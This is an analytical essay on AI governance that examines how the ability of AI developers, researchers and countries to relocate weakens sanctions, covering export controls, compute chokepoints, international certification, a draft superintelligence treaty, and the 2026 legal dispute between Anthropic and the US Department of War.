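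Two existing powers would let the president block most of this without a new vote in Congress. The Export Administration Regulations, the main American export controls on commercial technology, cover advanced AI chips. Shipping the chips abroad counts as an export even if the company still owns them. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president freeze assets and block transactions involving foreigners if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Woodruff expects that losing control of frontier AI would qualify. Woodruff thinks a recent ruling against President Trump's tariffs matters little here because tariffs are taxes and these would be outright restrictions. Breaking either set of rules can lead to prison.

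| What must move | How the government could stop it | What might still get out |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Refuse export licences and press manufacturers not to supply replacements | Capacity the company already has abroad |
| Money | Freeze assets and cut off banks that do business in the United States | Employees' own savings |
| Intellectual property | Block the transfer and prosecute the company's leaders | What employees remember |
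| Staff | Has little power to stop individuals | Anyone willing to emigrate |

The company could hardly move in secret. Smugglers often carry chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier developer would need to move millions, along with hundreds or thousands of employees. A highly capable model that appeared abroad without a long training run would also raise suspicion. The company could abandon its American assets and start again, but Woodruff thinks it would then fall behind its competitors unless it had been far ahead before the move.

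Legal power matters only if the president would use it. Woodruff points to support in both parties for keeping advanced AI in the country, and compares the likely reaction to the outcry that would follow if the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin announced a move to Canada. Moving to an allied country might not protect a company either, since the US government has threatened sanctions to make European companies obey its restrictions on Iran.

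The government's threat to block a move can work even if the company is unsure whether the government will act on it. Suppose a move costs 12 if the government allows it and 200 if the government blocks it halfway. With an even chance of each, the expected cost is 106, which is more than a federal sanction of 100. The company would then have far more to fear from the sanction than if it thought it could leave for 12.

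### Objections to Woodruff's argument

Readers of the essay asked how the government could be so strict with a departing company when it was letting Nvidia sell chips to China and American firms build data centres in the Middle East. Woodruff accepted this as weak evidence of a more permissive attitude but thought the cases differed. Chip sales earn profits for American companies, and the government can restrict them later, but it can't easily bring back a company that has left.

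Another reader pointed out that a developer could move to Europe and rent computers in the United States instead of owning data centres. That would change its legal home, but the US government could still cut off its access to those computers. A related objection was that today's chips will matter little in a few years, when new ones may be installed elsewhere. Woodruff's answer depends on American control over the equipment and software that chip manufacturers use, which is a chokepoint as defined earlier. One reader also doubted that export rules covered model weights. If they don't, the government would have to rely on IEEPA.

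The most serious objection is that a company can leave gradually. Foreign developers such as Mistral, a French company whose founders came from Meta and Google DeepMind, already recruit staff from American laboratories and buy American chips without much opposition from Washington. Woodruff replied that staff can leave but cannot take enough chips, money or intellectual property with them, and that a mass departure would provoke a stronger response than a gradual one. This is a good reason to doubt that a whole company could escape, but it is less convincing for a company that stays American and moves only one restricted project to a foreign subsidiary. Woodruff expects a backlash against gradual moves too, but the government's tolerance of overseas data centres suggests that it might not notice or object until much of the work had gone.

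Even if Woodruff is right about the federal government, the argument mostly does not apply to California. The state has no export controls or emergency economic powers, and a company can move to Texas without leaving the United States. California has to rely on companies wanting to keep their customers in the state.

A government that can stop a company from leaving may still not want to regulate it. Washington would block a departure because it wants the company's technology at home, and for the same reason it may avoid penalties that would slow the company down. In the earlier example of forbearance, the government chose not to penalize the company because it would lose 40 if the company left. If it instead expects to lose 40 from slower progress, it will make the same choice even when the company cannot leave.

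### Whether rules would lose the race

Companies that can't leave may still warn that strict rules help China. Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won the AI race. He says it assumes that faster development produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that being first brings more security than the lack of safeguards takes away.

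Abiri's evidence against a lasting lead is a public ranking in which people vote on the answers of competing models. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China. These figures make a permanent lead look unlikely, but they don't show that delay is harmless, because a few months can change who is ahead when competitors are only months apart. They do suggest that the new leader would not keep its advantage for long either.

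The warning also depends on Chinese developers facing lighter rules. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, including security assessments before some public releases. Baidu waited about six months for approval of its chatbot, ERNIE Bot. The rules are partly about political content, so they do not replace tests of catastrophic risk, but they do delay Chinese companies.

Abiri goes further and argues that good rules can speed up innovation, but his evidence for this is weaker. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which companies test new products under supervision. The sandbox cut the time to authorisation by 40%, and companies that completed it attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But the regulator chose who took part, so these may have been stronger companies from the start. A sandbox also eases the usual process, so it is a poor guide to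 the effect of strict rules.

Abiri argues that a country that races to develop AI without safeguards also makes dangerous capabilities available to its enemies. Rules that prevent models from helping people make biological weapons could therefore protect the country even if they slow it down. This is a reason not to remove safety rules in general, but it doesn't show whether a particular law's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

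He also doubts that regulation is the main reason companies move. In a survey by the industry group Tech Nation, 43% of British founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad, but in its evidence to Parliament the group stressed shortages of skilled staff and capital. Abiri cites a later paper by Bradford that attributes Europe's lag in technology mostly to its capital markets, bankruptcy rules, immigration policy and labour laws. If that is right, lighter AI rules would keep few of these founders at home.

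Abiri accepts that badly designed rules slow companies down. He cites research finding that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. Siegmann and Anderljung expect a similar pattern in AI, where large companies can spread the cost of compliance over more customers. A start-up may also have few local customers to lose and no data centres to abandon, so its threat to leave is often more believable than OpenAI's.

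## The view that sanctions should target what cannot move, or apply in every venue

Some researchers accept that exit weakens sanctions, at least against start-ups and single projects that can move easily, and propose two remedies. One is to withhold an input that the activity needs in every venue, usually computing hardware. The other is to get every venue to honour the same sanction. In the simple model, both raise the exit cost X.

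### Why computing hardware is a chokepoint

AI development needs data, algorithms, skilled people and computing hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that hardware is the easiest of these for an overseer to control.

Computing power is easy to detect, because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres in 2023 were as large as the Microsoft site in Iowa described as typical of those used to train GPT-4. Access to computing power is also easy to restrict, because whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, if necessary by unplugging it. But anyone can copy an algorithm once it is public. The American government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

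Hardware is easy to measure too, because officials can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, very few companies make it. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines made only by the Dutch company ASML, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop them. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data centre graphics chip design.

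Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs, and the trained model that results, as follows.

| | Hardware | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of detection | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Ease of excluding users | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Ease of measurement | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

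The low score for detecting trained models matters most for sanctions. Training a model needs a large cluster, but a single copy of the finished model may run on a small one, where an overseer would struggle to find it. Hardware controls are therefore much better at stopping someone from building a model than from using a copy they already have.

The company in the simple model faced a sanction of 100 but could leave for 12. Suppose chip suppliers everywhere now refuse to serve it after a breach. It loses 4 for each month without new hardware and needs six months to find another source, so leaving now costs 12 + 24 = 36. With an even chance of detection, the expected loss is 18, which deters a breach worth 10. If the company can buy smuggled chips after one month, leaving costs only 16 and the expected loss is 8, which is too low to deter the breach.

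A good chokepoint must therefore be an input that the target will soon need more of and can't quickly replace. A company that owns enough chips can keep working for some time after its supplier cuts it off. The overseer needs legal power over all the important suppliers, a way to tell which customers are using the input, and a way to cut off one customer without harming the rest. The suppliers also need a reason to obey, because a chip company that earns much of its revenue from the target has a reason to resist and may have exit options of its own.

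Few inputs meet all these conditions for long. Sastry and colleagues accept that better algorithms reduce the hardware a developer needs, and that some specialised models could be dangerous even though they need little hardware. Controls also give people a reason to smuggle chips, disguise their use or build a separate supply chain.

### Cloud providers as enforcers

A cloud provider can stop work already under way, whereas a chip manufacturer can only refuse the next order. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies which rent out computing power be legally required to secure AI systems, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers are doing and, in some cases, cut them off. Banks and airlines already do similar work for governments when they check identities and turn people away.

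Providers already hold much of the information they would need. Bills show who the customer is, and basic technical data can indicate whether the customer is training a large model or running one, and how much computing power the work has used. Providers can't currently tell what data the customer used for training, or whether it ran a required safety test, without access to its code and data.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, would have made American cloud providers identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend record keeping to domestic customers and add verification and enforcement.

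Heim and colleagues say the scheme's success depends on many countries adopting it, because AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. An American rule could cover American providers' data centres abroad, but customers could switch to foreign providers. Chip controls might close part of this gap, since foreign providers need chips too and exporters could require them to follow the same rules, but this would again require control over most of the supply. Heim and colleagues also warn that oversight could make it harder for American companies to sell cloud services abroad, especially to foreign governments.

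Enforcement through compute providers is harder against the largest developers, because several own their data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do. Heim and colleagues want providers' duties to cover their internal use of compute too, so some companies would be policing themselves. Even an independent provider may hesitate to cut off its biggest customer, for the same reason that a government may hesitate to punish the country's biggest employer. The government would have to inspect the providers and penalize those that ignored violations.

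### Why traders might honour a boycott

An overseer without a chokepoint could still make a sanction effective if every other venue refused to take the offender. The best-known example is the Maghribi traders, eleventh-century Jewish merchants who sent goods around the Mediterranean and relied on agents in distant ports to sell them. An agent could steal the goods or lie about the price, and dismissal would have been little punishment if another merchant had hired him the next week.

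Greif (1993) argues in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* that the traders solved this problem by forming a coalition. Members shared news about agents' conduct, and all refused to hire an agent who had cheated any of them.

In Greif's model, even a trader whom the agent never cheated has a selfish reason to join such a boycott. Suppose an agent could steal 10 from a cargo but would certainly be caught. An agent in good standing can expect ten more voyages if he is honest, because other traders will hire him when one employer runs out of work. He would lose all ten by cheating, so a premium of 1 per voyage over his other possible earnings is just enough to keep him honest. A banned agent can count only on the one trader who breaks the boycott. If that trader has work for four voyages, he must pay a premium of 2.5 per voyage to keep the agent honest.

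An agent in good standing is therefore cheaper to hire than a cheat, even for a trader who cares nothing about the original victim, but only while traders expect one another to keep the boycott. If they all expected the cheat to find work easily, he would cost no more to hire than anyone else.

The traders also dealt with one another as equals. Reason's *Trading on Reputation* explains that either man in a partnership could be the merchant in one transaction and the agent in the next, which Greif considered crucial. A trader who cheated as an agent could expect trouble when he later needed agents himself.

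Historians disagree about whether the Maghribi traders' coalition existed. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, say that none of the examples cited as evidence shows a coalition, and that the traders used courts to enforce their agreements. They accept that some traders formed a web of trusted associates, which helped. Greif rejected their criticism in *Contract enforcement and institutions among the Maghribi Traders*. The dispute makes the traders weak evidence that a boycott can work without courts, but it does not undermine the model's reasoning.

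That reasoning only partly applies to AI. A merchant who hired a known thief risked his own cargo, but a laboratory that hires a researcher dismissed for ignoring safety rules may expect no loss, because any harm would fall mainly on the public. The laboratory may even want someone who works faster and takes more risks. Each venue would therefore need some other reason to join an AI boycott.

### Certifying countries

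Governments have the same problem as laboratories, since a country may gain by hosting a developer whose products cause harm elsewhere. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose using trade to change that incentive.

"International Governance of Civilian AI: A Jurisdictional Certification Approach" proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would have to put minimum safety standards into law and show that it could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them chips and other inputs. A developer that moved to an uncertified country would therefore lose customers in certified countries and could lose its supply of hardware. The proposal is modeled on the international bodies that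 set standards for aviation, shipping and the prevention of money laundering. Port inspections and the global minimum tax use related methods.

In one version of the standards, developers would need a licence to train a model with more than about 10²⁴ operations (single arithmetic steps). Data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips would also need a licence and could not serve unlicensed developers.

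Trade restrictions usually suffer from free riding, because each government would like others to bear the cost of punishing an offender. Trager and colleagues suggest making the restrictions a condition of certification, so that a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. Countries would then have a selfish reason to take part, as Greif's traders did, but the arrangement depends on the most important markets staying in. Trager and colleagues accept that the departure of a key country could start a cascade that weakened or ended the agreement.

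Border enforcement would also be difficult. A customs officer can inspect a machine but can't easily tell where someone trained the model behind an online service. Trager and colleagues say that export controls would have to evolve to deal with software. Their proposal also excludes AI built under a state's direct authority for its military or intelligence services, so a government could still shelter restricted work in those programs.

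### A draft agreement that leaves no venue

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, go much further. They believe that AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks could cause human extinction, and they want to halt its development everywhere, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead.

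The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and move it into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and someone secretly training a model on them would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

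Limits on chips alone would not last because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of three each year according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a developer would need only 1/81 as much computation after four years. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research into training them across small scattered clusters. Each government would penalize violations on its territory. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and monitor where they work, which Scher and colleagues consider feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

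Governments would also have to prevent people from funding, hosting, teaching or otherwise helping with prohibited research. If a company in one country employed someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, all three governments would be responsible. This would close a common route for regulatory arbitrage, in which each country can claim that the important part happened somewhere else.

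Countries that stayed out of the treaty could not normally buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. They could still rent monitored chips in member countries, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end that access too. If a country tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its hardware. A country that left the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it would still face attack if it resumed work on superintelligence.

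Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China is willing to sign such a treaty, and suggest starting with joint declarations and information sharing. They also wrote in 2025 that existing models did not seem capable enough to greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence by doing research themselves. That is harder to assume now that leading laboratories give a growing share of their research to AI, and the draft treaty's controls on training would do less to slow research done by AI.

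### The last country to join

Each new member of an agreement can make staying out more attractive, because fewer holdouts remain to compete for the business that leaves. Suppose ten countries each have AI business worth 5 that would move to avoid strict rules. The holdouts split all the members' mobile business equally. Each member also shuts out the holdouts, costing each holdout 4 in lost trade.

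| Members | Holdouts | Business each holdout gains | Trade each holdout loses | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | −15 |
| 8 | 2 | 20 | 32 | −12 |
| 9 | 1 | 45 | 36 | +9 |

With these numbers, nine countries would join the agreement and the tenth would not. But the trade restrictions that Trager and colleagues propose would also reduce what a holdout could gain, since companies that moved there would lose access to members' customers and chips. If only half of the business still moved, the last holdout would gain 22.5 and lose 36, so it would do better to join.

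This reply is weaker for work that does not depend on foreign customers, such as a government's own programme or a model that a laboratory uses only for research. If a government believes that superintelligence would give it a decisive advantage, lost trade may not matter much to it. Scher and colleagues rely on the threat of force for this reason. They point out that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea left it and accepted sanctions rather than give up its weapons. The threat of an air strike might work better than sanctions, though a holdout that already had nuclear weapons could reasonably doubt that anyone would carry it out.

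### When the sanction is wrong

A researcher who would lose 12 by leaving loses that much if an overseer wrongly dismisses them, but may lose 100 if every laboratory honours the dismissal. A boycott also removes a useful check on false accusations, because nobody gives the researcher a second chance and so nobody finds out that the accusation was false. A Maghribi agent with an honest record would have faced the same problem if a former employer had maliciously accused him.

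Certification can harm careful companies because it treats every developer in a country alike. A company could lose its chips and foreign customers because its government failed an assessment. Trager and colleagues propose that the new organization monitor companies directly where governments lack the means, and that it help countries qualify. Kyrgyzstan received similar help in aviation after a 2016 audit, when experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its officials. Such help is useful to a poor country that wants to comply, but it does not protect a careful company whose government refuses.

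The MIRI draft gives an accused country five days to explain itself, and bars governments from punishing or blacklisting whistleblowers. A council would rule on disputes and review any use of force. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree before it could order an inspection of a suspected site. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, while every other country would have to accept their joint decision. Scher and colleagues also expect the two governments to watch each other through their own intelligence services, but a smaller country accused by both would have little protection.

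### Using a chokepoint for other ends

A government that controls a chokepoint for safety reasons can also use it to win a trade dispute or punish a rival. In *Weaponized interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) describe how many global networks grow around a few central points, often in the United States. A government with legal authority over those points and suitable institutions at home can collect information that passes through them or cut off its adversaries' access. The article's main cases are the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments.

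When President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018, the United States imposed penalties that reached foreign companies with no American presence. Farrell and Newman recount that European allies protested, but that the penalties still had force because of the United States' importance to global finance. An overseer that controls a chokepoint can therefore bind companies far outside its territory, even if other governments do not accept its purpose.

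A government may lose this power if it uses it too freely. Farrell and Newman warn about overuse and how targets respond. A country that expects to lose access to chips over an unrelated dispute has good reason to build its own chip industry, and Scher and colleagues note that China already has an emerging one. In the earlier example, the sanction worked when a company needed six months to replace its chips but failed when it needed only one month. Each time a government uses the chokepoint for another purpose, it gives more countries a reason to shorten the time needed to replace chips, which leaves less power to enforce safety rules.

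Sastry and colleagues propose that governments guard against misuse by leaving small-scale computing alone, reserving hardware controls for risks serious enough to justify action in advance, reviewing the list of controlled technologies regularly and following fair procedures. These limits are sensible, but the government that owns the chokepoint would have to impose them on itself. Sharing control would be a stronger safeguard. Scher and colleagues mention that switches could be installed in large chip clusters to let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's hardware. Neither could then quietly break the agreement and keep its computers, though either could threaten to use the switch in an unrelated dispute.

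## The view that exit protects people and firms from bad overseers

If every laboratory honours a boycott of a dismissed researcher, that researcher has nowhere to go, even if the dismissal was unjust. Overseers make mistakes, punish critics and sometimes serve the industries they should be restraining. On this view, the option to leave is valuable because it protects people even when the overseer behaves badly.

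An overseer can use a threat to extract a concession as well as to prevent a breach. If the overseer is certain to carry out the threat, a party will give in to any demand that costs it less than both the sanction (S) and the cost of leaving (X). With a sanction of 100 and no exit option, the overseer can make a company accept a demand that costs it 99. If the company can leave for 12, the same threat works only for demands that cost less than 12. Raising the exit cost therefore increases the overseer's power to enforce good rules and bad demands by the same amount.

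Regulatory capture adds to the danger. Suppose three large developers gained control of the only body that licenses the purchase of AI chips. They could have it refuse a licence to a start-up that threatened their business, and the start-up would have to close. If a second body also issued licences, the refusal might delay the start-up by only a few months.

### Leaving and speaking up

Hirschman thought the option to leave affects voice in two opposite ways. Managers listen more closely to people who could go elsewhere. But people who can leave easily have less reason to spend time complaining, and those who care most about quality tend to go first. One of his examples was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who would have protested hardest moved their freight to the roads, and the managers could rely on public money to replace the lost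 revenue.

The option to leave helps most when people have it but have not yet used it. Suppose 20 researchers at a laboratory object to a risky release, and management will back down if at least 15 of them would resign over it. If competitors would hire all 20, the researchers can threaten to resign and stop the release. If nobody would hire them, few can risk making that threat. But if the eight most worried researchers have already left over earlier disputes, only 12 remain and the release goes ahead.

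Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic later that month. His co-lead, Ilya Sutskever, left the same week and soon founded another company, Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI disbanded their team. Leike could criticise his employer with little risk to his career because other laboratories wanted him, but OpenAI also lost two of the people best placed to object to its later decisions. They might not have achieved more by staying, since by Leike's account management had been neglecting the team for some time.

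Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. This gave them more control over safety than they had as employees, and it gave people who left OpenAI later, such as Jan Leike, somewhere to go. It also added a competitor, which may have put pressure on every laboratory to move faster.

An employer can weaken this protection by financially penalising people who leave and speak out. Under OpenAI's departure agreements until 2024, former staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported them, and said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

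Staying can also be a mistake. Hirschman discussed American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but remained in government, where colleagues came to treat them as official doubters and discounted their predictable objections. An AI lab's safety team could have its objections discounted in the same way if everyone knows its members will never resign.

### The Department of War's demand and Anthropic's refusal

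In early 2026 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, tried to make Anthropic accept new contract terms by threatening its business with other customers. Defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The contract barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department began asking in autumn 2025 for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written with AI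 surveillance in mind. He also offered to help the department switch suppliers.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Using the Act would have taken away even the option of giving up the contract. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

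The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", including work unrelated to the military. The department issued the formal designation in early March, based on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

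Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the department had relied on two laws.

| | District court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 law on military procurement | A 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| First ruling | Suspended the measures on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
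| Main ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the department by 2–1, 25 September |
| View of the motive | Retaliation for public criticism | No unlawful retaliation |

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found that Anthropic could not change or shut down a model once the department had installed it, and that the department tested each model before installing it. The government offered no evidence against this. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say they were "very close" to a new contract, which was hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic was a saboteur. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring contractors from all business with the company.

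The appeals court saw the danger differently. *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. On that reasoning, a supplier can be a risk without intending sabotage. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief for the government, argued similarly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin's decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Lin had found, however, that the two restrictions existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

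Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the appeals court's decision. She had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that the full court would probably agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018. The case was still open that month. Anthropic had Lin's judgment against the wider bans, but the appeals court's decision let the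 department exclude Claude from its own supply chain.

### How much Anthropic's alternatives protected it

Anthropic could refuse because it had other customers. Its direct agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million over two years, although Anthropic also earned money from other agencies and through contractors. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", so much of the threatened loss came from customers other than the department. A customer that stops buying leaves the supplier free to sell to others. Hegseth's order to contractors was an attempt to block those other sales and so make exit more expensive.

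Before the court suspended it, the order led more than a hundred business customers to contact Anthropic with worries about dealing with the company. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government argued that Anthropic's revenue had grown between April and June, but Lin gave this little weight because the injunction was already in force. For the same reason, we can't tell from the growth whether loyal customers would have been enough to protect the company without the court.

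The courts reduced S, and other customers reduced X. The injunction came 27 days after the president's order and suspended the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. It did not require the department to keep buying Claude. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, so that part of the sanction stayed in place while the case continued. A smaller company that depended on military work might have run out of money before either court gave its main ruling.

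The option of moving abroad seems to have helped Anthropic less. Moving would not have brought back its American government customers, and Woodruff's argument suggests that Washington could have stopped the company from taking its chips with it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, writes that the fight could not have happened this way in Europe. That might make Europe more attractive to a new company, but it gives an established American developer little protection.

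The department had an exit option too. Anthropic's contract restricted what the department could do with Claude, and Hegseth told the company that many other suppliers would not raise the same concerns. Olivier Alais, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, notes that within hours of blacklisting Anthropic, the department signed a deal with OpenAI that apparently had similar safeguards. He calls a safeguard that rests on one company's willingness to lose money "a single point of failure". If the next supplier accepts fewer restrictions, the first supplier's refusal does not stop the use it objects to.

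### Choosing among licensed regulators

A company might have some choice of overseer without being able to escape oversight. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments require companies to buy regulatory services from licensed private regulators. Clark works at Anthropic, which is part of the industry the scheme would regulate.

The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators then compete to find ways to achieve it. They may write rules, inspect companies, penalize violations or build software that continually samples a bank's transactions. A company that thinks its regulator is incompetent or unfair can hire another, but it must always have one. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better technical methods than a government could develop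 on its own, while elected governments keep control of the goals.

Companies might choose the weakest regulator. To prevent this, governments would audit the regulators and license only those that could meet the required outcomes. Suppose a regulator can earn an extra 30 a year by being lax, which attracts companies that want to avoid safety work, and its licence is worth 100. If an audit has a 50% chance of catching it and ending its licence, the expected loss is 50, which is more than the gain, so the regulator does better to stay strict. If the chance is only 20%, the expected loss is 20 and the regulator does better to be lax.

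Audits work best for harms that happen often enough to measure. A government can compare fraud rates across banks every month. But if lax supervision leads to a catastrophe once in twenty years, most annual audits will find no harm, so auditors would have to judge the regulator's methods instead of its results. Judging methods brings back some of the technical difficulty that the scheme was supposed to avoid.

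The regulators may also be able to leave. Hadfield and Clark want them to operate in many countries, with governments free to recognise one another's standards. This would spare companies duplicate tests, but a regulator that lost its licence in one country could try to get one in a laxer country and serve the same companies from there. To prevent this, the first government would need the power to withdraw recognition as well as the licence.

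### Open weights as insurance

The provider of a hosted model, or the government that controls the provider, can cut users off with little warning. After Trump's order, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed it within about a week. Staff at those agencies had done nothing wrong. A user who has already downloaded an open model can keep running it after such an order if they have the hardware.

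The protection is like insurance, because users pay for it before they know whether they will need it. Suppose a hospital would lose 24 if a provider cut it off, and thinks the chance of this is 10% a year. Its expected loss is 2.4 a year. If keeping an open model ready costs 1 a year and would prevent the whole loss, the hospital should keep one. If the open model is much worse and would prevent only a third of the loss, the expected benefit is 0.8 a year, which is less than the backup costs.

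Countries can make the same calculation. Alais describes many states in Europe and the Global South as "tenants on someone else's digital land", with no part in the contracts that decide how American companies' models may be used. Open weights would give such a state a model that no foreign company can withdraw, but the state would still need chips to run it, and a government that controls the chips could put pressure on the state. Even a user who never switches gains some bargaining power, since the provider knows that the user can leave.

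A fraudster whom a provider has rightly banned can download the same model, and an overseer has few ways to enforce restrictions on that copy. The value of open weights as insurance therefore depends on how often providers and governments wrongly cut off access, and on what people banned for good reason could do with the model.

### When the party leaving is in the wrong

Exit protects reckless people as well as wronged ones, and the person who leaves chooses how to explain the departure. A researcher who ignored safety rules can tell a new employer that the old one was timid or vindictive. In the Zoph case, outsiders could not tell whether the reported accusation of unethical conduct was justified, and OpenAI had an incentive to doubt the accusation because it wanted to hire him.

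Companies are also poor judges of their own conduct. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, criticises the Department of War's designation but does not present Anthropic as a reliable safeguard. On 25 February, the day before Amodei's refusal, the company weakened its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Its chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's stand on two military uses may have been right, but the public had no way to hold it to its other promises.

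An independent reviewer could separate some of these cases. Other venues might agree to honour a sanction only after the reviewer upheld it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a sanctioned party loses 12 if it can move freely and 100 if every venue refuses it, and that the reviewer upholds 90% of deserved sanctions and 20% of undeserved ones.

| Arrangement | Average loss if the sanction is deserved | Average loss if it is undeserved |
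|---|---|---|
| The party can move freely | 12 | 12 |
| Every venue honours every sanction | 100 | 100 |
| Venues honour only sanctions that the reviewer upholds | 91 | 30 |

With this reviewer, guilty parties lose about three times as much as innocent ones. If the reviewer upheld 60% of deserved sanctions and 50% of undeserved ones, guilty parties would lose 65 on average and innocent ones 56, and the review would hardly be worth the delay.

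Lin's order contains several tests that such a reviewer could use. She asked whether the government had given Anthropic notice, shown it the evidence and let it reply before acting. She also asked whether the government would have done the same without the company's public criticism, and noted that it had not explained which milder measures it considered. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer suggested one such measure at the May hearing, which was for the department simply not to buy the model. A reviewer could answer these questions without knowing whether Claude is safe enough for war. A panel of laboratories could use them equally well to review a researcher's dismissal.

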